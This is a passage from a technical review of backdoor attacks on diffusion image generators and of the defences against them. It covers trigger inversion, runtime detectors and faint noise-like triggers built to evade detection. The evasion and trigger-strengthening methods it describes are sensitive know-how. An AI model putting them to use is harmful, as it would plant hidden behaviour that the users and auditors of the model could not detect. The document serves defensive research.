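If the true trigger is g, the left side exceeds the right by ½(‖g‖² − ‖r − g‖²) on average for triggered noise. The estimate r can therefore be rough, as long as it is closer to g than an all-zero guess is. For a white square of 14 × 14 pixels, ‖g‖ is 24.2. TERD's average error for BadDiffusion triggers was 20.7, which could be accurate enough if those triggers had a similar norm.

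In the CIFAR-10 tests, with 100 clean and 120 backdoored models for each attack, neither check made a mistake. Without retraining, the model check also worked on larger images, score-based models and consistency models, which can generate an image in a single step. Recovering a trigger took 11 to 24 minutes on one A100 graphics card, less than 1% of the time needed to train the model. Both stages were necessary, because with the first alone the detector identified only a third of clean models as clean.

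The defender needs the weights, the noise schedule and some reference models, but no clean images. The attack also has to follow the form the defense assumes. When Mo and colleagues weakened TrojDiff's trigger to a tenth of its strength, detection got worse, but the quality of the model's ordinary images also dropped.

### Diff-Cleanse

Elijah and TERD both recover the trigger from the network's predicted noise. Jiang and colleagues instead look for a pattern that makes the finished pictures alike. A pretrained image encoder turns each generated picture into a list of features Z_i, and the search minimises

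ℓ_s = 1 − average cosine similarity between Z_i and Z_j

Natural triggers make even clean models produce meaningless pictures. To keep the search away from these, Jiang and colleagues penalised pictures whose entropy fell outside a wide range, from 0.1 to 8.5. Entropy is low for flat colours and high for random noise. Without the penalty, detection accuracy fell from 97–100% to 51–75%, depending on the attack.

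The defender computes the gradient for the trigger search from the closed-form noising equation, so the search does not have to backpropagate through the sampler. A model counts as backdoored if at least half of the images fall into one cluster of very similar features. This threshold is fixed in advance, so the defender needs no reference models.

Detection accuracy on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models was 97% for VillanDiffusion with deterministic samplers on CIFAR-10 and 100% in every other group. The recovered triggers produced the target in 83% to 100% of runs when the target was a single image and in 71% to 73% when it was a class.

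The method may have trouble when a backdoor has several unrelated targets. If three targets were equally likely, the largest cluster would contain only about a third of the pictures, unless the search found a pattern that favoured one of them. A plain black target would also incur the entropy penalty.

Diff-Cleanse removes the backdoor by pruning. Each channel in the network is a group of weights θ_k, and its importance to a loss L is roughly

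Σ_k |θ_k · ∂L/∂θ_k|

Jiang and colleagues estimate how much the loss would change without each channel's weights, once for clean inputs and once for triggered ones. They delete the 1% to 2% of channels where the two estimates differ most, then fine-tune the rest, using the unpruned model's output on clean inputs as an extra guide. The defender needs the model's weights for this stage, and either some clean images or images generated by the model.

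The attack success rate fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. An existing method that deletes the channels least important for clean images achieved the same drops but had to remove 7% to 13% of channels. Pruning based on the recovered trigger also worked when that trigger was poor at activating the backdoor, so it depends less on the quality of the inversion than one might expect.

It harmed ordinary images more than Elijah's removal step did. FID rose by 2.8 to 4.1, apparently in points rather than percent. For TrojDiff models on CIFAR-10 with DDPM, it rose by 4.05. That would nearly double the FID of about 4.7 that Chen and colleagues reported for such models. In Elijah's tests, TrojDiff's FID rose by only about 4%.

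### PureDiffusion

Truong and Le (2024), in *PureDiffusion*, returned to Elijah's loss and extended it beyond the first step. For BadDiffusion, they derive the multiple of the trigger in the network's output, λ_t, and get the one in the training label, √(1−ᾱ_t)/(1+√α_t). It depends only on the noise schedule, so it is the same for every trigger. A defender without the schedule can plant a trigger of their own, δ̂, in a copy of the model and measure λ_t as the network's output multiplied by δ̂ and divided by ‖δ̂‖². The search for the real trigger δ then minimises

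L_MDS = E‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − λ_t δ‖²

Here x_t comes from running the sampler on triggered noise down to step t, and the gradient must pass back through all those steps. To save memory, the 2024 version used only the first 10 steps of generation. In its tests on ten pairs of trigger and target, all with BadDiffusion, the recovered triggers succeeded in 69% to 100% of runs, compared with 0% to 100% for Elijah's.

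In the 2025 version, Truong and Le used the first 50 steps and added formulas for the other two attacks. These formulas do not match what the networks learn. For TrojDiff with γ = 0.6, the formula gives about 0.2 at t = T, although the label contains no trigger. For VillanDiffusion, the formula gives half the amount that a model trained for deterministic samplers adds. Measuring λ_t on a copy avoids the error only if the defender plants the same kind of backdoor as the attacker.

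A second loss in the 2025 version doesn't depend on λ_t:

L_DC = E‖[ε_θ(x_t¹, t) − ε_1] − [ε_θ(x_t², t) − ε_2]‖²

Much like TERD's comparison, it requires consistent output across two draws of noise, but at steps reached by running the sampler. The first loss alone gave triggers that succeeded in 92.8% of runs but were 29.8 away from the original. The second alone gave triggers that were closer, at 19.3, but succeeded in only 72.9% of runs. Using the first and then the second gave 93.1% and a distance of 18.3.

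The 2025 version flags a model if it fails either TERD's KL check or a second test, which compares how varied the pictures are with and without the recovered trigger. A model fails the second test if the trigger makes its pictures at least five times more alike. When the backdoor had three targets, the second test caught only 52% of the models, while the KL check caught 97%. The second test did better with triggers close to ordinary noise.

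Truong and Le compared the defences on 100 clean and 200 backdoored models. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each caught.

| Attack | TERD, usual triggers | PureDiffusion, usual triggers | TERD, harder triggers | PureDiffusion, harder triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 96.2% | 100% | 11.7% | 92.6% |
| TrojDiff | 92.5% | 100% | 65.5% | 98.3% |
| VillanDiffusion | 88.9% | 100% | 5.8% | 76.2% |

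TERD's perfect record in 2024 therefore depended on the triggers in its tests. PureDiffusion did much better, although it missed almost a quarter of the VillanDiffusion models with harder triggers. Truong and Le chose those triggers themselves, including warning signs and a larger stop sign, so the comparison may favour their method.

These papers do not clearly explain what makes a trigger hard to recover. The small stop sign is classed as a usual trigger in the detection test but as a difficult one in a separate recovery test. In the recovery test, the trigger that TERD reconstructed never made a DDPM produce the hat. TERD and Elijah also recovered this trigger poorly at a 10% poison rate, although Mo and colleagues had reported perfect detection at rates down to 2%.

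Planting a backdoor in a copy of the model and passing a gradient through the network both require the weights, although Truong and Le describe a "gray-box" version of PureDiffusion for defenders who lack them. A defender with the weights needs no clean images to recover a trigger, and the search takes about 40 seconds on a consumer graphics card. The KL check also needs several clean models to set its threshold.

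### Strengthening an attack

A recovered trigger sometimes works better than the original. In one of the 2024 tests, the original trigger, a warning sign, produced the cat in 62.5% of runs, compared with 93.8% for the version Elijah recovered and 100% for PureDiffusion's. Truong and Le suggest that recovered triggers contain less detail and are easier for the network to recognise. The search may also compensate for BadDiffusion's training, which places the trigger over photographs, because it optimises the pattern on plain noise.

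An attacker can run the same search, starting from the original trigger instead of random values, to find a trigger that needs less training. In the 2025 experiments, the improved trigger succeeded every time after 20 epochs of backdoor training, while the original reached only about 90% after 100 epochs. The improved trigger matched that rate after five epochs.

These results also point to a possible weakness in TERD's check on the initial noise. If several patterns can activate the same backdoor, a check built around one recovered trigger may miss the others.

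## Detecting or blocking the backdoor during generation

Defenders use trigger inversion to examine a model before anyone uses it, and they need the weights to do so. They can also intervene while the model is running, by changing the sampler so that the backdoor fails or by checking each input and rejecting suspicious ones. Some of these methods work without the weights, but each misses certain kinds of trigger.

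### Clipping the predicted image

Chou and colleagues found the simplest defence by accident while working on BadDiffusion. At each step, the sampler works out the predicted clean image, limits every pixel to the range from −1 to 1, and uses the result in the ancestral update:

x̂_0 = clip((x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t) ε_θ(x_t, t))/√ᾱ_t)

x_{t−1} = [√α_t(1−ᾱ_{t−1})/(1−ᾱ_t)] x_t + [√ᾱ_{t−1} β_t/(1−ᾱ_t)] x̂_0 + σ_t z

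Equation 11 in the paper has a minus sign in front of the x̂_0 term, where the standard formula has a plus. The minus is almost certainly a misprint, because it would move the sampler away from the image it had just predicted.

The table shows results for CIFAR-10 models with the grey box as the trigger. It leaves out the 10% and 90% poison rates, where some of the published values contradict each other.

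| Target and poison rate | FID, unclipped | FID, clipped | MSE, unclipped | MSE, clipped | Structural similarity, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, 20% | 8.89 | 8.90 | 0.00001 | 0.109 | 0.28 |
| Hat, 50% | 10.25 | 10.11 | 0.00001 | 0.101 | 0.33 |
| Hat, 70% | 11.97 | 11.32 | 0.00001 | 0.096 | 0.36 |
| Box in corner, 20% | 12.86 | 12.99 | 0.00015 | 0.050 | 0.33 |
| Box in corner, 50% | 20.10 | 19.85 | 0.00002 | 0.039 | 0.46 |
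| Box in corner, 70% | 28.52 | 28.11 | 0.00001 | 0.027 | 0.59 |

Clipping hardly changes ordinary images, but it doesn't fully remove the backdoor. With structural similarity again as a rough hit rate, the hat still appears in more than a quarter of triggered runs, and the box in the corner appears in more than half at the highest poison rate.

Chou and colleagues suggest that clipping weakens the trigger's influence and returns generation to its ordinary path, but they leave the mechanism to future work. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, offers an explanation. A BadDiffusion network outputs the noise plus about ½√(1−ᾱ_t) r, where r is the stamped image. Putting this output into the formula for the predicted clean image gives

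x̂_0 = y + [(1−√ᾱ_t)²/(2√ᾱ_t)] r

At t = T, √ᾱ_t is about 0.006 and r is multiplied by about 78. For the example pixel, with y = 1 and r = −0.5, the predicted value is about −38, which clipping changes to −1.

The value is so extreme because the network's output includes only half of the trigger as noise. The formula treats the other half as part of the image and divides it by 0.006. The backdoor depends on this large value because the ancestral update at t = T multiplies x_t by 0.99, and the x̂_0 term restores the missing 1% of the trigger. After clipping, the term restores almost nothing. The trigger at this pixel would then fade to about 40% of its strength over the first 100 of 1,000 steps, which fits the explanation Chou and colleagues suggest. Clipping does little harm to a clean model, because its best prediction is an average of training images and so always lies between −1 and 1.

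A model trained for deterministic samplers adds twice as much of r to its output. The same calculation then gives

x̂_0 = y − (1−√ᾱ_t) r

This is about 1.5 for the example pixel at t = T, and clipping reduces it only to 1. Nearly all of the trigger is now in the predicted noise, which clipping does not change.

The VillanDiffusion results are broadly consistent with this. VillanDiffusion tested clipping on CIFAR-10 models with a stop sign as the trigger and either a hat or a box in the corner as the target. With most deterministic samplers, the trigger still produced the target, and the FID of ordinary images rose sharply. Only ancestral sampling kept FID stable.

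The match may be partial. The calculation assumes BadDiffusion's trigger schedule, 1 − √ᾱ_t, which is a special case of VillanDiffusion's general formula. VillanDiffusion also describes clipping every latent, which could mean x_t itself rather than the predicted clean image. Clipping x_t would explain the damage to ordinary images, because many ordinary noise values lie outside the range and a deterministic sampler adds no fresh noise to replace what clipping removes.

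Anyone who controls the sampling code can add clipping without retraining the model or rejecting any inputs. Clipping should have little effect on TrojDiff, whose special sampler already computes a predicted image within the normal range. It should also have little effect on backdoors triggered by captions, because the network learns the ordinary score for the target.

### Checking the initial noise

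*DisDet* checks the noise before generation begins. The defender needs to see the noise but doesn't need the model. The check has three steps:

1. Sort the noise values into a histogram with 50 bins and convert the counts to proportions.
2. Calculate the KL divergence between this histogram and one made from ordinary Gaussian noise.
3. Reject the input if the result reaches a threshold, set at the average score for clean noise plus three standard deviations.

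The false-alarm rate on clean inputs is below 0.2%. The table shows average scores for clean noise and for two triggers, TrojDiff's Hello Kitty and a pair of glasses added with BadDiffusion.

| Dataset | Clean noise | Threshold | TrojDiff | BadDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.067 | 0.183 | 0.269 |
| CelebA | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.165 | 0.260 |

The check rejected every input with either trigger. The threshold is lower for CelebA because its images are larger, so their histograms include more values and vary less by chance.

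*DisDet* did not study patch triggers separately because it considered them a special case of blended triggers and easier to see. However, a histogram records how often each value occurs but not where, so a small patch could easily go undetected. For example, a 3 × 3 pixel TrojDiff patch covers 27 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 input. A bound on the KL divergence shows that such a patch would raise the average score by at most about 0.02. For a 14 × 14 box that lowers each value by 0.5, the limit is 0.024. An average clean input's score would have to rise by 0.036 to reach the threshold, so *DisDet* would usually miss both.

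The check also misses triggers in a caption or an input picture, because the noise is ordinary in those cases. A service that draws its own noise has little need for the check unless someone has tampered with its random numbers. The check is most useful where customers can supply their own noise.

### Comparing several outputs

A defender who can only send inputs to a model and see the results can test whether an input keeps producing the same picture. *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes several slightly different copies of each input and generates a picture from each. It alters noise inputs by adding a little more random noise, with a weight such as 0.01, and captions by adding an unrelated phrase such as "Iron Man" to the end. The pictures should then differ unless the input contains a trigger, which should keep producing its target.

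A pretrained image encoder converts each picture into a list of features. The program calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of pictures, combines these into one score, and rejects the input if the score is above a threshold. The defender needs a small set of clean inputs to choose the threshold, but doesn't need the diffusion model's weights. Four variations of the input were enough for stable results. In a test on CIFAR-10, the check increased the average time per image from 0.82 to 2.10 seconds.

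In the table, precision is the share of rejected inputs that contained a trigger, and recall is the share of triggered inputs that the check rejected. AUC is the probability that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Models tested | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise triggers, CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
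| Noise triggers, CelebA | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Caption triggers, faces | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Caption triggers, Pokémon | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

If the tests used equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs, these figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 7% for noise triggers and 15% to 19% for caption triggers. At the caption rate, a service that handled a million clean captions a day would wrongly reject about 150,000 to 190,000 of them. TERD made no mistakes on the same noise triggers, but it requires access to the model's weights.

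Guan and colleagues support the method with a theorem that clean outputs remain more varied than triggered ones. The theorem assumes that clean outputs are already more varied by a certain margin, so the real support for the method comes from the experiments.

The sampler may also matter more than the paper suggests. The tests with noise triggers used DDPM. If those runs used ancestral sampling, its fresh noise would make a clean model produce different pictures even from the same input. With a deterministic sampler, two nearly identical noise inputs should give similar pictures in a clean model too, and a weight of 0.01 might then be too small to separate clean inputs from triggered ones.

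Guan and colleagues acknowledge that UFID has trouble when the triggered pictures are as varied as ordinary ones. They tested an attacker who exploits this by training the trigger to produce a mixture of target and clean pictures. UFID became less accurate as the share of clean pictures rose, but the average MSE from the target also rose above 0.15, which they count as a failed attack. The pictures behind that average could still include many exact copies of the target. An attacker who can try the trigger several times might accept a lower success rate to avoid detection.

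DADet (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to models that take an image as input. According to the summary in *Backdoor Sentinel*, which discusses it alongside methods that need access to the model's internals, DADet looks for a loss of variety in the outputs. Such a check would probably miss a trigger with varied targets. It may also work poorly in repair tasks where most of the image is intact, since even a clean model then produces similar results each time.

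### Reading the attention maps

Comparing outputs takes several generations per caption. T2IShield, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead examines a text-to-image model's internal activity during one generation. The denoiser's cross-attention layers produce a map for each word in the caption, showing which parts of the picture that word affects. Normally, the maps for "dog" and "beach" highlight different areas. A trigger can control the whole picture and make the maps for the other words resemble one another. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) calls this effect the "Assimilation Phenomenon" and notes that T2IShield uses it in two detection methods.

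The defender needs access to the attention layers. T2IShield can also identify the trigger word and edit the model to remove its effect. Guan and colleagues quote T2IShield's published precision and recall as 0.80 and 0.95 for VillanDiffusion, and 0.96 and 0.85 for one version of the text-encoder attack *Rickrolling the Artist*. With equal numbers of clean and triggered captions, these figures would imply false-alarm rates of about 24% and 4%.

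T2IShield depends on the trigger affecting how the other words in the caption shape the picture. It may miss a trigger that only adds a small mark in one corner, because the rest of the caption can still control the picture as usual. It is also unlikely to detect a trigger in the initial noise, which it was not designed to find.

*Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tracks attention during generation and proposes two detectors based on unusual changes in attention to the marker that ends the caption.

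### Following the predicted noise

The method in *Backdoor Sentinel* requires less access than T2IShield. It assumes that a company keeps its weights secret but agrees to give an auditor the noise its model predicts at each step, along with the same records for 500 clean prompts. For each prompt, the auditor calculates how much the prediction changes between neighbouring steps:

d_t = MSE(ε_θ(x_t, t, c), ε_θ(x_{t−1}, t−1, c))

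The clean prompts provide a mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t for each step. The auditor flags a prompt if, at any step in the noisier 60% of the process,

d_t > μ_t + k_t σ_t

The multiplier k_t ranges from 2.5 at steps where clean prompts vary most to 6 at steps where they vary least. A fixed multiplier of 3 would cause more false alarms, because the check covers many steps and one high value flags a prompt.

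*Backdoor Sentinel* compares this detector with T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I. NaviT2I measures how strongly the network's neurons react to each word in the first step of generation. The table gives each detector's accuracy on five backdoors in Stable Diffusion v1.4, with the better of the two versions shown for T2IShield. Half the prompts in each test contained the trigger, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

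| Attack | Effect of the trigger | T2IShield | UFID | NaviT2I | *Backdoor Sentinel* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | Replaces the whole picture | 72.4% | 91.9% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| BadT2I, invisible character | Adds a patch | 51.6% | 50.9% | 91.4% | 93.8% |
| BadT2I, sentence | Adds a patch | 51.1% | 58.9% | 74.5% | 91.2% |
| EvilEdit | Turns a dog into a zebra | 51.0% | 54.2% | 63.4% | 74.4% |
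| Personalisation | Turns a dog into a toy dog | 59.1% | 66.7% | 52.7% | 74.9% |

UFID and T2IShield work best when the trigger replaces the whole picture and perform near chance when it only adds a patch, as expected of methods that look for similar pictures or attention maps. NaviT2I is less effective against the personalisation attack, which affects the predicted noise mainly in the middle and later steps.

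*Backdoor Sentinel* is the source of all these test results, so the comparison may favour its own detector. T2IShield's published precision and recall for VillanDiffusion correspond to an accuracy of about 86%, compared with 72.4% in these tests.

The paper doesn't report a separate false-alarm rate, but the 96.2% accuracy in the VillanDiffusion test means that the detector wrongly flagged at most 7.6% of the clean prompts. For EvilEdit, the accuracy is too low to give a useful upper limit on false alarms. Accuracy on the invisible-character attack stayed above 93% with 20 to 500 sampling steps. On the larger model SDXL, average accuracy over four attacks fell to 78.5%.

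All the backdoors in these tests used caption triggers. A noise trigger might not produce the same signal, because BadDiffusion's training label changes smoothly from one step to the next. A network that learned this label well could switch to the target without a sudden jump in its predictions.

Guidance settings can also disrupt the check, because they change the size of the predicted noise. Detection became much worse when the clean records used a guidance value of 7.5 and the user chose a different one, so the auditor would need separate clean records for each value. The auditor also has to trust the company's records, which is reasonable if the company downloaded a backdoored model by mistake but not if it planted the backdoor itself.

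*Backdoor Sentinel* tested two ways to train a backdoor to evade the detector. In the first, the attacker trained the BadT2I backdoor only on the less noisy steps that the detector ignores. The backdoor never worked, probably because the main contents of the picture are already settled by that stage. In the second, the attacker added a penalty for large changes between neighbouring predictions. This made detection less accurate but noticeably damaged the pictures, with and without the trigger.

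### Repairing the model after an alarm

Once the auditor has flagged a prompt, the company can use it to repair the model without knowing which part is the trigger. A language model writes 100 longer versions that keep the original wording intact. For each version, the company generates one picture with the backdoored model and another with a reference model that responds normally to the flagged prompt. It then fine-tunes the backdoored model on the suspicious steps with the loss

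‖ε_θ(x_ref,t, t, c) − ε‖² + 0.1 cos(ε_θ(x_ref,t, t, c), ε_θ(x_poison,t, t, c))

Here x_ref,t and x_poison,t are noised versions of the two pictures. The first term trains the model to denoise the reference picture correctly when the trigger is present. The second term pushes the model's predictions for the two pictures apart, which disrupts the path to the target. Fine-tuning takes 50 updates, or about three minutes on one A100 graphics card.

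| Attack | Success before | Success after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, invisible character | 100% | 0% | 39.27 | 43.52 |
| BadT2I, sentence | 100% | 0% | 41.19 | 46.62 |
| EvilEdit | 46.8% | 4% | 36.28 | 44.36 |
| Personalisation | 92.9% | 2% | 54.80 | 35.11 |

FID here compares pictures from trigger-free prompts with those from a clean model. The average barely changes, from 42.89 to 42.40, because FID improves greatly for the personalisation attack but worsens by 4 to 8 points for the other three attacks.

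Both terms of the loss matter. With the first term alone, the average attack success rate after repair was 39.2%, compared with 1.5% for the full method. Restricting training to suspicious steps also helped. When the company spread the same 50 updates over all steps, the average success rate was 29.7%. For the BadT2I sentence attack, training on all steps needed about 200 updates to bring the success rate close to zero, after which the FID of ordinary pictures was 50.62.

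The repair can start only after someone has used the trigger and the detector has caught it, so a backdoor that nobody has activated yet would remain in the model.

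## How the defences hold up against triggers made to resemble noise

Researchers tested most noise-trigger defences on visible patterns, such as a grey box or a stop sign. These patterns move the noise far from its usual distribution, and Elijah, TERD, PureDiffusion and DisDet are all designed to detect this shift or its effect on the network. Three newer attacks use triggers that look like ordinary noise, so these defences have much less to detect. In the published tests, trigger inversion failed almost completely against these attacks, although some of the results are hard to interpret.

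### How faint the triggers are

A trigger's norm ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of its squared values, limits how well anyone can detect it. Suppose a defender knows δ exactly. The best check on the noise measures how far each draw extends in the direction of δ. For ordinary noise, the result has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The trigger raises the mean to ‖δ‖. With the threshold halfway between the two means, the check gets both kinds of input wrong at the rate

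error rate = Φ(−‖δ‖/2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. The table applies this to CIFAR-10, using the limits that each paper sets on its trigger.

| Trigger | Norm | Rise in expected sum of squares | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square, 14 × 14 pixels | 24.2 | 588 | practically 0 |
| Li, Ma and Cheng, values up to 0.2 | at most 11.1 | at most 123 | below 1 in 10 million |
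| UIBDiffusion | about 3.6 | about 13 | 3.6% |
| TooBad | at most 3.7 | at most 14 | 3.1% |

The sum of squares varies by about 78 between ordinary draws, and the last two triggers change it little by comparison. DisDet would probably miss all three faint triggers, because they raise its score by at most about 0.02, too little to push an average input over the threshold.

### Three ways to find a faint trigger

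In the first of these attacks, Li, Ma and Cheng alternately adjust the trigger and the diffusion model while limiting the size of each trigger value. Their poisoned examples end in noise that contains only the trigger, without BadDiffusion's background photograph, so the model trains on the same kind of input that later activates the backdoor. On CIFAR-10 at a 5% poison rate, the average MSE was 0.003, and the FID was 11.76, compared with 12.80 for a clean model. Training took about three days on one graphics card, and about twelve days for 256 × 256 pixel faces.

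They also describe a version that draws a new trigger for every input, which they consider stealthier. As written, it adds a second draw of Gaussian noise to the first, which doubles the variance. This raises the expected sum of squares from 3,072 to more than 6,144, and a defender could detect the change by measuring the standard deviation of the noise.

In *UIBDiffusion*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2024) start from universal adversarial perturbations, faint patterns that make an image classifier misread most pictures. They train a small network, guided by a classifier, to produce such a pattern, then plant the pattern as the trigger using VillanDiffusion's noising process. Their trigger succeeded in 100% of runs, compared with 43.75% for a pattern made by the original method for fooling classifiers.

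Han and colleagues say their trigger shifts the noise about as much as a visible one does, and that it escapes detection because it has no clear pattern. But its small size may matter just as much. In their own measurements on CIFAR-10, the trigger changes a picture by a distance of 1.80, compared with 6.21 for earlier triggers. (These distances apparently use pixel values from 0 to 1, so the table above doubles the first one.)

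TooBad uses a clean diffusion model to search for the trigger before planting any backdoor. Truong and Le noticed that some triggers bring a clean model's output closer to the target, so they search for a pattern that does this to leave less for the later training to change. Their earlier finding that some recovered triggers work better than the originals also suggested that the choice of pattern matters. To keep the trigger faint, they allow it to change only a fifth of the noise values, each by at most 0.15.

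### Less poison and less training

The table shows the attack success rates that Truong and Le measured on CIFAR-10 after 50 epochs of fine-tuning, with a hat as the target.

| Poison rate | VillanDiffusion, stop sign | UIBDiffusion | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 5% | 38% | 16% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 74% | 99% |

At a poison rate of 0.5%, or 250 of the 50,000 training images, TooBad's success rate was above 85%. With two other targets, it was 83% for a cat and 81% for a stop sign. At a poison rate of 5%, TooBad reached nearly 100% success within three to five epochs, while the earlier attacks needed 30 to 50 epochs at a poison rate of 10%. The trigger search takes about five minutes, in addition to roughly two hours of fine-tuning.

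These results are easier to compare by the number of poisoned examples shown to the network during training, counting repeats. A poison rate of 0.5% for 50 epochs and a rate of 5% for five epochs both give 12,500 examples. VillanDiffusion's 96% result used 250,000, twenty times as many. The poison-rate tests start at 0.1% rather than zero, so they do not separate the effect of training on poisoned examples from the effect the trigger already has on a clean model.

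The size of TooBad's advantage is uncertain because results for the older attacks vary widely between papers. Han and colleagues reported 100% success for UIBDiffusion at a 5% poison rate, while Truong and Le measured 16%, although both teams fine-tuned for 50 epochs with the same target. For score-based models at a 50% poison rate, Han and colleagues reported only 12%, while Truong and Le measured 65%. Truong and Le also reported that VillanDiffusion succeeded in 76% of runs on a latent diffusion model at a 10% poison rate. In the original VillanDiffusion tests, a backdoor in a latent model had no measurable effect even at a 50% poison rate.

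### Why a faint trigger should misfire

The success rates are surprisingly high for such faint triggers. A backdoored network, like a defender who checks the noise, can respond only to differences between triggered and ordinary inputs. If the norm is 3.7 and triggered noise produces the target 98% of the time, ordinary noise must produce it at least 4.8% of the time. For a success rate of 99%, the minimum is 8%. These limits follow from the same statistics as the error rates above and hold for any network and sampler. None of the three papers includes this calculation.

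UIBDiffusion should misfire even more often, in at least 10% of ordinary runs at a success rate of 99%. That many copies of one picture should make FID noticeably worse. But with a shoe as the target and a 5% poison rate, Han and colleagues measured a better FID with poisoning (19.07) than without it (20.34). Truong and Le also report good FID scores for TooBad. The triggers in these tests may therefore have been stronger than the published limits suggest. If so, their faintness does not fully explain why the defences failed.

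The conflict disappears for larger images. A 256 × 256 pixel image has 196,608 values, so a trigger within TooBad's limits could have a norm of almost 30. No single value would change much, but a network could reliably recognise the trigger, and so could a defender who knew the pattern.

### Detection and removal

Truong and Le tested three defences that use trigger inversion. They also tested versions of TooBad without one of its two limits. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each defence detected.

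| Attack | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, stop sign | 14.8% | 86.2% | 100% |
| TooBad, no limit on the size of values | 10.2% | 76.7% | 100% |
| TooBad, no limit on the number of values | 3.3% | 12.0% | 14.1% |
| TooBad, both limits | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| UIBDiffusion | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the evasion comes from limiting the size of the values. TERD had already performed poorly against harder visible triggers in Truong and Le's 2025 tests, but PureDiffusion did much better in them, so its drop to zero here is more striking.

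The paper also reports an overall accuracy of 0% for the last two rows. These rows probably cover only backdoored models, which would make the detection rate the more useful figure. If the tests did include clean models, an accuracy of 0% would mean that the defences flagged every clean model as backdoored.

The recovered triggers are far too large. Their average distance from the true TooBad trigger was between 40.2 and 41.2, while an all-zero guess would be at most 3.7 away. The searches must therefore have ended at patterns with norms of at least 36. By TERD's measure, such a pattern differs from ordinary noise more than twice as much as the white square does, so TERD should have flagged it unless clean models produce equally large patterns. Elijah's search starts at a norm of about 32 and may never come near a faint trigger.

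In their own tests, Han and colleagues found that Elijah missed UIBDiffusion at all seven poison rates from 5% to 90%. They contradict this in their appendix, where they write that Elijah detected the trigger but could not reconstruct it. Elijah's removal step left the attack success rate at 100% and made ordinary images worse, raising FID by 5 to 15 points at poison rates of 20% and above. TERD's check on the initial noise correctly accepted all the ordinary noise, but it also accepted all the triggered noise. Han and colleagues took their results for visible triggers from Mo and colleagues' published work, in which the check made no mistakes.

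Li and colleagues tested four defences on CIFAR-10:

- **Fine-tuning on clean data.** After five epochs on the whole training set, the MSE was 0.007, so the backdoor still worked.
- **Adversarial Neuron Pruning.** The model collapsed to black or meaningless images, and the error in the recovered target stayed between 0.19 and 0.28.
- **Clipping.** The MSE rose only from 0.0031 to 0.0035 at a 5% poison rate and did not change at 40% or 50%.
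- **Elijah.** It recovered a noisy pattern that made the model produce black images instead of the hat.

These results are limited evidence about invisible triggers because the defences may have failed for other reasons. Adversarial Neuron Pruning had already failed as a detector for BadDiffusion's visible triggers. Li and colleagues also trained their models for deterministic samplers, so at t = T the correct output contains the whole trigger, as a clean model's would. That alone could defeat Elijah, which searches for half the trigger. Clipping also failed to stop visible triggers in most of VillanDiffusion's tests with deterministic samplers. The TooBad experiments are better evidence because they used a stochastic sampler and compared versions of the same attack with and without each limit.

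### A common benchmark

In *BackdoorDM*, Lin and colleagues ran nine attacks under one protocol. Four put the trigger in the noise: BadDiffusion, TrojDiff, VillanDiffusion and the attack by Li and colleagues. The other five target text-to-image models: Pan and colleagues' data poisoning, BadT2I, *Rickrolling the Artist*, the personalisation attack and EvilEdit. Of the four defences, Elijah and TERD address noise triggers, while T2IShield and a method that slightly changes the caption address text triggers.

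The invisible trigger did far worse in the benchmark than in its original paper. With a cat as the target, Li and colleagues reported an MSE of 0.00001 and an FID of 12.56, while Lin and colleagues measured 0.095 and 58.19 in the benchmark. BadDiffusion did much better than the invisible trigger on both measures in the same benchmark. At an FID of 58, a user would probably notice the poor image quality before looking for a backdoor. Li and colleagues trained their main models from scratch for 400 epochs, so shorter training in the benchmark might explain why its results were worse than theirs.

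Elijah's removal step did not change this attack's MSE. That agrees with Li and colleagues' finding, but it is weak evidence of evasion because the backdoor already worked poorly. Elijah also had limited success in removing other backdoors, whereas An and colleagues had reported that it reduced the attack success rate to zero. TERD achieved 100% detection, as in its original paper, but Lin and colleagues ran it only on BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. The benchmark therefore didn't test TERD against a faint trigger, and it doesn't include UIBDiffusion.

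### Defences that nobody has tried on these triggers

Elijah starts its search far from any small pattern, and TERD's loss rewards larger patterns. A defender who expects a faint trigger could instead restrict the search to small patterns, but none of the three attack papers reports testing such a defence. The restricted search might still fail, because a faint trigger changes the network's output less, and ordinary prediction errors could hide the difference.

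If TooBad's triggers really stay within their limits on CIFAR-10, a defender may be able to detect the backdoor by generating pictures from ordinary noise, without searching for the trigger. At the minimum misfire rate of 4.8%, a hundred such pictures would contain about five copies of the target on average, and the chance of seeing none would be below 1%. This check would be much less useful for larger pictures, where a faint trigger doesn't have to misfire.

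Checks on the output, such as UFID, should depend less on how the trigger looks. However, UFID works only when it receives triggered noise, and *TEMPO-Diffusion* points out that an attacker usually cannot supply this noise on a victim's machine. Diff-Cleanse can examine a model in advance and might find a larger pattern that activates the same backdoor.

Newer defences are also untested against these triggers. *Backdoor Sentinel* appeared four months before TooBad, and its experiments used caption triggers in Stable Diffusion. Tests of defences against faint noise triggers mainly used small CIFAR-10 models, so it is unknown how well the attacks or the defences would work on a large text-to-image model.
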